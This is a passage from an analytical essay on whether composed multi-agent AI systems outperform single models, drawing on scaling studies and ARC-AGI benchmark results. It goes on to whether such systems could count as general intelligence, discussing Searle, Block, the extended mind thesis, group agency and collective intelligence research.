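*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. It compares a single agent with four kinds of group: agents that worked separately, agents that reported to an orchestrator, agents that debated as equals, and agents that combined orchestration with debate. The agents in each group used the same kind of model, so most of the study is about copies in different roles.

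The table shows the average score of a single agent and of the best kind of group for each task. The best kind was chosen after the scores were known, so the comparison is biased in favor of groups.

| Task | Single agent | Best group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 |
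| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% | +0.6 |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, which can study news, company filings and operations at the same time. Groups with an orchestrator scored 81% higher than a single agent, which tended to search sources one at a time and cover too few of them.

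In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The group split this work among three agents, with one handling the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although looking up the recipe took no time and all three could already see the inventory. Every kind of group did worse than a single agent. The agents that worked separately did worst, scoring 17.0%, which was 70% lower than the single agent's score.

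This pattern suggests that a composed system would do better if it could recognize when to leave a task to one agent. Across the six tasks, the simple average is 45.5% for a single agent and about 44% for a group with an orchestrator. Choosing the better of the single agent and the best group for each task would give

$$\frac{63.1+66.4+34.7+35.0+52.2+56.8}{6}\approx51.4\%$$

Four-fifths of the improvement over a single agent comes from financial analysis. The software and command-line results are also imprecise, because each combination of model and arrangement was tested on only 20 tasks.

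Kim and colleagues say they gave single agents and groups the same number of tokens, but their figures make this doubtful. A single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and an orchestrated group 46.3%. With equal budgets, the two should have had almost the same success per thousand tokens, yet they report a rate more than three times higher for the single agent. If the groups did use more tokens, their failure at planning looks worse, and some of their gain in financial analysis may come from the larger budget.

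They also propose a rule of thumb: adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule comes from a statistical model in which, leaving out some smaller terms, the benefit of more agents is proportional to

$$0.040-0.236\,P$$

Here $P$ is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above or below the average. The benefit reaches zero at $P=0.040/0.236\approx0.17$, or a score of about 45%. But the 95% range for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so from that uncertainty alone, the zero point could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

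The second coefficient is also uncertain once the analysis accounts for having only six kinds of task. Kim and colleagues treat a more robust result as support for their rule, but it shows only that groups tend to do well where single agents do well. The rule matched 94% of the model and task combinations in software and command-line work, but asking whether a task splits into independent parts is probably safer than relying on a 45% threshold.

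Kim and colleagues came closer to testing different specialists in a small experiment with 13 groups of mixed models on the web task. Mixed orchestrated groups scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model. Debating groups gained 2.0 points, mostly because of their stronger member. But the models differed mainly in how capable they were, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of specialists.

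In the same experiments, strong agents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak agents under a strong one. This supports the idea that a referrer needs less ability to recognize a problem than a specialist needs to solve it, at least for web searches. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial system for this kind of work, in which a lead agent plans the research and creates other agents to search in parallel.

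Larger groups need much more coordination. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns, $T$, grows with the number of agents, $n$, as

$$T\approx2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

This predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with a measured 7.2 for a single agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit in building applications, where tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups. A low token count doesn't mean the software was good, so this result is about token use more than ability.

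### Facts divided among four agents

A group can also fail when its members together hold all the right information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which four copies of one model chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. Each copy knew some facts the others didn't, and the facts they all knew favored the wrong option.

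Suppose four agents are choosing between two houses. They all know the same three advantages of House A and one of House B, and each knows another advantage of House B that the others don't. Each agent sees A ahead three to two, but if they shared everything they knew, B would win five to three.

The agents could discuss the choice before they voted. Anthropic ran 400 trials for each of several of its models. Groups of Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single coin toss for the whole group would have been right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

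The groups had all the facts they needed, and their members could understand them. The groups failed because agents didn't share facts that only they knew, or because the other agents gave those facts too little weight. This directly measures how much dividing information can reduce performance, but it doesn't test specialists, since the four agents had the same training.

Real specialists could do better or worse than copies of one general model. An endocrinologist who sees low sodium knows why it matters and may insist on it, while a copy of a general model may drop the point when three others disagree. But a psychiatrist may not understand the endocrinologist's argument, a problem that four copies with the same training don't have.

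One remedy is for each agent to send all its facts to a single agent, which then decides alone. A GP does something similar by keeping one record of what every specialist has found. Pooling the facts won't work if there are too many for one agent to handle, or if a hospital and an insurer refuse to show each other their files. In those cases no agent has all the facts, so the single agent that scored nearly perfectly with them isn't a realistic alternative.

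Anthropic also tested a task that suits groups better. It gave 45 copies of a model a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Copies of Mythos Preview that shared the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million tokens. Copies that searched separately found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million.

But about half of the group's flaws were in parts of the software that the separate agents had no instructions to search. In the parts that both searched, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Some copies in the group also built their own tools and learned to look for particular kinds of flaw, so the group developed something like specialists without anyone training separate models. The experiment doesn't show how much this specialization added to the group's total.

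Assigning roles in advance was less successful. When Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game, it told some groups which teams to form and gave others a chief executive. Neither made much difference, and all the games were bad. Copies of the same model also tend to think alike. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name.

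### Who was ahead on ARC-AGI-2, and for how long

A composed system can quickly lose its lead on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle: 21 with GPT-5.2, seven with Google's Gemini 3, and one with Claude Opus 4.5. In some attempts the model works from the puzzle as text, in some it works from a picture, and in some it writes a program to transform the grid. If the early attempts agree, the system skips the more expensive ones.

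Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and each picks the two answers it rates highest. The two answers with the most points become the system's two permitted guesses. A simple vote among the attempts would work badly on the hardest puzzles, where the models often agree on the same wrong rule. If 12 attempts give one wrong answer and three give the right one, a vote picks the wrong answer, but a judge may notice that only the three account for every example. On the public puzzles, the judges solved seven more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote would have.

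When ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, announced the system's result on 3 February 2026, it had the highest verified score:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement system | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, December version | 45.1% | $77.16 |

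Land's system scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 alone but cost about 20 times as much, partly because failed requests had to be repeated. The extra spending doesn't fully explain the higher score, because Deep Think cost almost twice as much as Land's system and scored far lower.

The system combines models from three companies, but they aren't specialists in different fields. GPT-5.2 handled text, pictures and code, and it made most of the attempts. Land also tried judges from all three companies and found that three copies of GPT-5.2 did better. The result is therefore mainly evidence that varied attempts and a good judge help.

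On 12 February, Google upgraded Deep Think, which 9to5Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think gets ‘major upgrade’ aimed at practical applications* (2026) describes as a "specialized reasoning mode" of Gemini. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* gives its score as 84.6%. It is not quite right to call Deep Think a single model, or to say that it beat a composed system within nine days.

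Doshi (2025) explains in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* that the December version of Deep Think explored several hypotheses in parallel. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, an earlier version generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. If the February version works the same way, both leaders made many attempts and selected among them. Land combined three companies' models from outside, while Google appears to have built the process around its own model.

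The nine-day gap is also misleading. Land submitted his system on 15 December, using the models available then, so the two results were about two months apart. Claude Opus 4.6 is a better sign of how fast single models were catching up. It scored 68.8% in The Decoder's table, four points below Land's system and 31 points above Opus 4.5.

Land expects better models to raise his design's score but reduce its lead over them. Some narrowing is inevitable on any test with a maximum score, because a system can beat a model that scores 54% by up to 46 points but one that scores 84.6% by at most 15.4. A shrinking lead on an old test therefore doesn't prove that composition has stopped being useful. Only a harder test would show whether the lead returns.

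Even the human score on ARC-AGI-2 comes from a group. Land's table gives people 100%, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that two to ten people tried each puzzle and at least two solved it. One person might have solved only some of the puzzles. Crediting a group of AI models with every puzzle that any two of them solved would raise their score as well.

### Orchestrators that learn and models that improve

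In most of these systems, people decided in advance how the agents would work together. An orchestrator could instead learn from experience which agents to use and when to use only one. Kim and colleagues cite a system by Zhang and colleagues that searches for a suitable arrangement of agents for each question and matches the performance of other systems at 6–45% of the cost. They also cite Dang and colleagues, who found that the gains from a "puppeteer" orchestrator came from small groups of agents passing work around in loops.

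A learned orchestrator could avoid some of the failures in the Minecraft task by giving the whole job to one agent. However, saving money does not show improved ability. To show that it benefits from using several companies' models, an orchestrator would have to beat the strongest of them on the same budget. It would also have to beat a version of itself that could call only that model, since otherwise the gain might come from better planning or extra attempts.

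Better models leave less room for composition to improve on them. For example, MAI-DxO's panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across a range of models, but by only 3.3 points for o3. Better models may also cooperate more effectively, since Mythos 5 lost far less than Anthropic's other models when its facts were divided among agents. Composition could therefore become less necessary for ordinary problems but more reliable for very large ones that can be divided into parts and that one agent couldn't finish in time.

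### Separating specialists from extra attempts

None of these experiments tests the specialist thesis properly. Even the comparison of software routers, which used different models, relied on models with overlapping abilities. The proof by Liao and colleagues concerns specialists that each learned a different task, so an experiment with five copies of one model given different job titles could neither confirm nor refute it.

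A better experiment would start with one general model and train separate copies in, say, medicine, law and engineering. Researchers would also train one generalist on all the same material. They could then compare four systems, each with the same tools, equally careful instructions and the same total budget for answering:

- the generalist, working alone for longer
- several attempts by the generalist, with a judge
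- copies of the generalist in different roles, with an orchestrator
- the three specialists, with the same orchestrator

The tasks should include problems from one field, problems that split into parts from several fields, and problems in which each step depends on another field's answer. An injury caused by a badly designed machine, for example, could involve all three specialists. If the specialists beat the copies in different roles, their advantage would come from their training, because everything else would be the same. If they also beat the generalist working alone, the benefits of dividing the knowledge would outweigh the drawbacks.

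DeepSeek already trains specialists from a general model and then distills them into one generalist, so it has most of what the experiment requires. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with the next general model and specialists trained from it, so that neither side has the advantage of being newer.

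## Whether a composed system's capability counts as general intelligence

If a composed system could do everything a capable adult can, some people would call it generally intelligent. Others would call it a useful arrangement of parts, none of which is generally intelligent. People already disagree in a similar way about one model combined with software that manages its memory, which is much simpler than a panel of specialists.

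### One model with two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC tests. This version replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each completed level at the test's launch was

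$$\min\left(1,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the AI took, and $h$ is the number taken by the second-best of ten people who were new to the game. An AI that takes twice as many actions as that person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra in two harnesses, at several settings for how much the model reasons:

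| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces older material with a summary, which is called "compaction".

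OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every action in the official harness that OpenAI examined in July. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A person in this position would have to work out the game again before each move, from incomplete notes.

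ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% as the comparable figure because every model runs under the same conditions, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them. Many news reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

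TNW draws too sharp a contrast between the assembled system that scored 99.9% and the model that OpenAI sells. Any developer can turn on the same memory features, as TNW acknowledges, and OpenAI uses them in its own products. The Standard harness is also software around a model, so neither score measures the model alone. The Provider Adapter adds neither a second model nor a specialist in games.

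A more useful distinction is whether the harness contains somebody else's solution. In one experiment described by The Decoder, a hand-built harness helped Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game its builders knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. The builders had evidently solved much of the familiar game themselves. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all users, as long as companies report the settings and the cost.

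ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them separately. Its testing policy lists Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of *Large Language Models and Emergence*, on the academic panel that reviews its methods but not individual results. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia enabled Claude Opus 5 to clear every level. The model had scored 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

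Astra learned the benchmark's games quickly. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In a statement OpenAI published at the launch, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described this as effectively human parity on the benchmark. These results don't show that Astra is AGI, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that they do. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

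The lower score isn't obviously below human performance either. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. People would probably score higher on the official test, because its games are easier, but the estimate suggests that 100% is a demanding standard for one person.

### What definitions of AGI allow

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't limit the number of models, so a thousand specialists would qualify if they did the work well enough and with little supervision. A system that needed staff to choose the specialist for each job would fit the definition less well because it would be less autonomous.

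*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) takes a similar approach, classifying systems by what they can do, not how they do it. The paper also treats learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help as important to generality, so a referrer that recognizes when no specialist is suitable would contribute to the system's generality. Bratton and colleagues' essay for the DeepMind Institute is even more open to composition, since it expects that AGI may come from societies of agents.

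Hendrycks and colleagues set a stricter standard in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), requiring an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten equally weighted abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, working memory and long-term memory storage. GPT-5 scored 57% in total but zero for long-term memory storage.

"A Definition of AGI" warns against "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a missing ability in another. A model that can't form lasting memories may seem to remember a project because its software puts the whole history into the prompt. A search engine can also hide a model's unreliable recall of facts it has already learned.

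The warning is easiest to justify when the substitute eventually fails. Suppose a model can read 1 million tokens at once and its work adds 20,000 tokens a day. After 50 days the history no longer fits, and some of it must be dropped. An employee would also have forgotten many details by then, but would have become better at the job. If the software could preserve that kind of improvement for years, the remaining objection would be about where the memory is stored, which matters little to someone who only wants to know what the whole system can do.

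Compaction during an ARC game is a milder case. It helps a model remember what happened earlier in one task, while Hendrycks and colleagues are worried about models that can't retain what they learn across many tasks. A high score with compaction wouldn't show that Astra could retain what it learns across tasks.

Their scorecard also shows why adding up specialists' scores can be misleading. Ten models, each with a different one of the abilities and none of the others, could score 100% between them, but the one with perfect mathematics couldn't read the question. A composed system should get credit for an ability only if its other parts can use that ability when they need it.

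Krakauer and colleagues would ask for compact ideas that work across many problems, and Chollet would ask for efficient learning, so neither would accept a wide range of skills alone as general intelligence. Most of these disagreements are about what a system's performance proves, which philosophers were discussing long before language models existed.

### A referrer that understands nothing

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back characters that they read as sensible answers, although he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing more than he has in the room, so running a program isn't enough for understanding.

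According to the systems reply, one response to Searle's Chinese room argument, Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. If this is right, a system can understand Addison's disease even if its router has no knowledge of hormones, just as a person can understand the disease even though no single brain cell does.

Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can say that the memorized rules would form a second system that used Searle's brain and might understand Chinese even though he didn't. Searle found this absurd, but his own lack of understanding doesn't prove that the second system lacks it.

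Searle's memorizing the rule book resembles distillation, which moves the skills of several models into one. If moving the rules into his head doesn't create understanding, moving specialists' skills into one set of weights shouldn't create it just by putting them in the same place. The move might still make a difference if the single model found connections between the skills that the separate specialists had missed. But the connections would then explain the difference, and a composed system could have them too.

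Searle accepted that the room could answer the questions. His argument is about understanding, so it doesn't refute a definition of AGI based only on performance. The systems reply can't show that a given panel of specialists is intelligent. It only rebuts the claim that the panel isn't intelligent because the referrer doesn't understand the answers.

### The machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against defining intelligence by performance. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour and store them all in a machine. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could talk as well as a person for an hour, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that the intelligence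 in its answers would belong to the programmers.

Nobody could build this machine. Suppose each word in a conversation could sensibly be followed by any of ten others. The number of possible conversations of only 100 words would be

$$10^{100}$$

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, too few to store every sensible hour-long conversation, so a real machine that can talk sensibly for an hour must produce its answers some other way. Stuart Shieber has defended conversation as a test of intelligence on similar grounds. Block's argument is still an objection to defining intelligence as performance, because a definition must also cover imaginary cases. It is a much weaker objection to using performance as evidence about real machines.

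Each specialist in a panel can handle new problems within its own field, so the panel is more than a lookup table. But a simple referrer may come close to being a lookup table for whole fields, because its designers decide which kinds of problem exist and which specialist handles each. If they foresaw a problem that combines engineering and medicine, the system may handle it very well because of the designers' foresight, not its own.

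The best test is therefore a problem that nobody could have prepared for. ARC Prize comes fairly close by keeping its official games private, though it acknowledges that some could leak over time because it has to send them to the companies' servers. But the format is public, so developers can train models on similar games.

There is some evidence that a single model can depend on its developers' foresight much as a panel of specialists does. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic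 used.

### Notebooks and specialists as parts of a mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that outside aids can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes too. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because it does for him what Inga's memory does for her.

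Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person consults as part of that person's mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can easily get at its contents, and trusts them automatically. He also wrote them down because he had already accepted them. A library book he might open once a year wouldn't qualify.

By these standards, there is a good case for counting the memory features in the Provider Adapter as part of Astra's mind, if it has one, because they are always available during a game and preserve the model's own reasoning. There is a similar case for the notes in the Standard harness, so Clark and Chalmers would have trouble counting the notes as part of the model while treating the retained reasoning as outside help.

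Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that an object doesn't become part of a thinker's thinking just because it is closely connected to the thinker. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a long calculation, but the pencil isn't doing mathematics. They also pointed out that human memory has regularities that notebooks lack. For example, people remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, while Otto can read every line of his notebook equally well.

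The differences between brains and notebooks matter for explaining how human memory works, but they seem less relevant to whether Otto can find the museum. Adams and Aizawa's objection is also weaker against a panel of AI specialists than against a notebook. A specialist that diagnoses retinal disease does some of the thinking itself, so the system's intelligence doesn't have to be an extension of the referrer's.

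If a language model can send messages to AlphaFold, we can't conclude from this that the language model understands protein folding, or even that the two programs form one intelligent system. That depends on how well the language model can use AlphaFold's predictions, for instance by noticing that one conflicts with an experimental result.

Clark and Chalmers's conditions also fit referral rather badly. A good GP doesn't trust a specialist's letter automatically, as Otto trusts his notebook. If a psychiatrist blames depression for all the woman's symptoms, the GP should ask about her low sodium. A composed system that met the condition of automatic trust would be more like one extended mind but worse at medicine. So automatic trust can't be a general requirement for a system's parts to count toward its intelligence.

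### When a group has views of its own

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) gives a better account of specialists who disagree. It argues that an organization can be an agent if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them reasonably consistently. A company can decide to enter a market and stick to that plan even though no employee controls every part of it.

Consistency is harder for a group than it looks. Suppose three advisers are deciding whether a manufacturer is liable for an injury caused by its machine. The manufacturer is liable only if the design was faulty and the fault caused the injury.

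| Adviser | Was the design faulty? | Would a fault like that have caused the injury? | Is the manufacturer liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each adviser is consistent, but the group, voting by majority on each question, accepts both conditions for liability and rejects liability. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can always produce complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every consistent combination of individual opinions, gives all members equal influence, and uses the same rule for every question.

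Specialists can reach a consistent view as a group because they don't need equal influence on every question. The engineer can decide whether the design was faulty, and the doctor can decide whether it would have caused the injury. Here the engineer says yes and the doctor says no, so the manufacturer isn't liable. The group's conclusion depends on somebody having split the question correctly.

An orchestrator can do this for AI specialists, and it can also check new answers against earlier ones. A router that only forwards messages can do neither. If it sends one question to a legal model and later sends a related one to an engineering model, nothing prevents the answers from contradicting each other. The system may therefore lack a consistent position on any subject, even if its specialists have extensive combined knowledge.

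An open network is even less likely to be an agent. The patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe might solve problems in every field without its parts sharing a goal or view. It would then resemble a market, which can supply a city with food even though no buyer or seller plans how to feed it. We could reasonably say the network provides general capability, but it would be odd to ask what it believes.

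Being an agent isn't enough for general intelligence either. List and Pettit's examples of agents include a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. We can use their account to judge whether a composed system is one agent, but not how much it can do or how well it can learn.

### Whether groups have a general ability

Psychologists have tried to measure general ability in human groups. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people in groups of two to five a variety of tasks, such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation and helped predict how well groups later did on a more complex task.

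The group factor correlated only weakly (0.15) with members' average intelligence. It was more closely related to how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes and how evenly they took turns speaking.

Other researchers couldn't reproduce these results. Barlow and Dennis (2016) found no such factor in groups that worked together through computers. Bates and Gupta (2017) tested 312 people across three studies and found that individual intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for the effect of turn-taking. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalyzed earlier data and doubted that it showed a general factor.

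Part of the disagreement about individual intelligence may be statistical. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, but the average scores of randomly formed groups of three vary less:

$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{3}}\approx8.7$$

When groups differ less in average intelligence, its effect on their performance is harder to distinguish from the effects of other factors. A weak correlation in a small study is therefore poor evidence that members' intelligence doesn't matter.

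*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the largest analysis, supports the existence of a group factor. It combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups and found a general factor that predicted performance on other tasks. It also concluded that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skills. Woolley and Thomas Malone co-authored both this analysis and the original study, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Still, data from 1,356 groups provide much better evidence than any single failed replication.

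Even a robust factor wouldn't show that narrow specialists can form a general intelligence. Everyone in the groups could understand every task. The factor also describes differences between groups, and groups could differ consistently even if all of them were bad at every task.

The method could still be useful for AI. Researchers could combine each of ten orchestrators with each of ten panels of specialists and test all 100 systems on many kinds of task. If some orchestrators improved the results on nearly every task, whichever specialists they were paired with, they would have a general ability to coordinate. If scores depended almost entirely on the specialists, the systems would have little general ability beyond that of their parts.

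### Criteria for a general system

The arguments suggest five things to look for in a system: how many tasks it covers, whether it can handle unforeseen situations, whether it learns, whether one process controls it, and whether it can run without people repairing it. A hospital is a useful comparison because it is the best-known example of specialists and referrers working together.

| Criterion | Hospital | Single model | Composed system |
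|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Wide within medicine | Wide but uneven | Potentially the widest |
| The unforeseen | Good, because staff can improvise | Varies with how unfamiliar the problem is | Depends mostly on the orchestrator |
| Learning | Staff learn and procedures change | Learns within a task, but its weights usually stay fixed | Can add tools or specialists, if it has a way to make them |
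| Unified control | Partial | Yes | Yes with an orchestrator, no in an open network |
| Independence from human repair | Its own staff do most repairs | Limited | Limited, with more connections to repair |

Coverage is necessary for generality, but Block's machine shows why it can't be enough. Coverage is also the easiest criterion for developers to meet by adding parts, even if nothing in the system gets better at learning.

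Hospitals handle unforeseen problems well. In early 2020, they faced COVID-19, a disease in which no one specialized. They moved surgeons and nurses to new jobs, turned operating rooms into intensive care units, and changed their treatments as evidence came in. They could do this because their specialists were also general learners who shared a language and had years of everyday experience. Hospitals are therefore good evidence that a group of specialists can be general, but they give little reason to think a group of narrow programs can be.

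AI systems may be starting to build their own specialists. In one setup, ARC Prize let Astra run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added one program for combat and another to predict where patrols would move, and checked the predictions against what happened. The result was a small composed system, and no human had to foresee which parts it would need. ARC Prize credits Astra's performance to the model and its tools together, because the people in its tests could not run code.

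This system is much closer to general intelligence than a fixed panel of specialists, because it identified what it was missing and built it. But that ability came from one capable general model, and each program it built was useful for only one game. Adding more programs would make the system faster at games it had already seen, but no better at new ones.

A system needs some unified control to keep its judgments consistent and carry out a long plan, but people don't have perfect control either, since they sometimes break their own resolutions. A hospital works with only partial control because doctors can decide about their own patients while managers decide about budgets. It seems better to require enough coordination to finish the tasks than to require a single process that directs everything.

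Whether a composed system deserves credit for handling a new task depends on whether it adapted without human repair. The hand-built harness that failed on an unfamiliar game would presumably have done better if its developers had rewritten it for that game, but then the developers would have done the learning. The same is true when developers notice each failure of a composed system, train a specialist and connect it to the router. The developers and their software may together form a general intelligence, but the software doesn't yet qualify on its own.

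The hospital seems to have an unfair advantage here because its repairers are already inside it. A fair comparison would draw the boundary first and then count only repairs from outside. For an AI system, the boundary would exclude its developers. The system should still be able to ask people for information, because a capable adult starting a new job also reads manuals and asks colleagues questions, though she doesn't usually need anyone to modify her brain.

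Researchers could test all five criteria together by giving a composed system and a group of adults the same new jobs for a year. Both could use tools, study and ask questions, but nobody could change the AI system from outside. The jobs would need to combine several fields and change during the year. If the system learned them about as well and as quickly as the adults, it would be hard to deny that it was generally intelligent just because it had many sets of weights. If it could do only the jobs for which it already had specialists, it would be useful but not generally intelligent.

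### Whether the composite is one conscious subject

A system that passes that test might not be conscious, and even if it is, it might not be a single subject. A hospital has hundreds of conscious employees, but few people think the hospital itself has experiences.

Theories of consciousness disagree about what would make a system conscious. Global workspace theory links consciousness to making information available to many parts of a system at once, which an orchestrator might do. Integrated information theory links it to the physical causes and effects within a system, and its supporters think a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness however well its programs performed.

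Philosophers disagree about whether groups of people can be conscious. Christian List, who believes that groups can be real agents, argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018) that they probably aren't conscious, because their members are too loosely connected. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Two composed systems with identical test scores could differ in how their parts are connected, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether either system contains one conscious subject, many or none.
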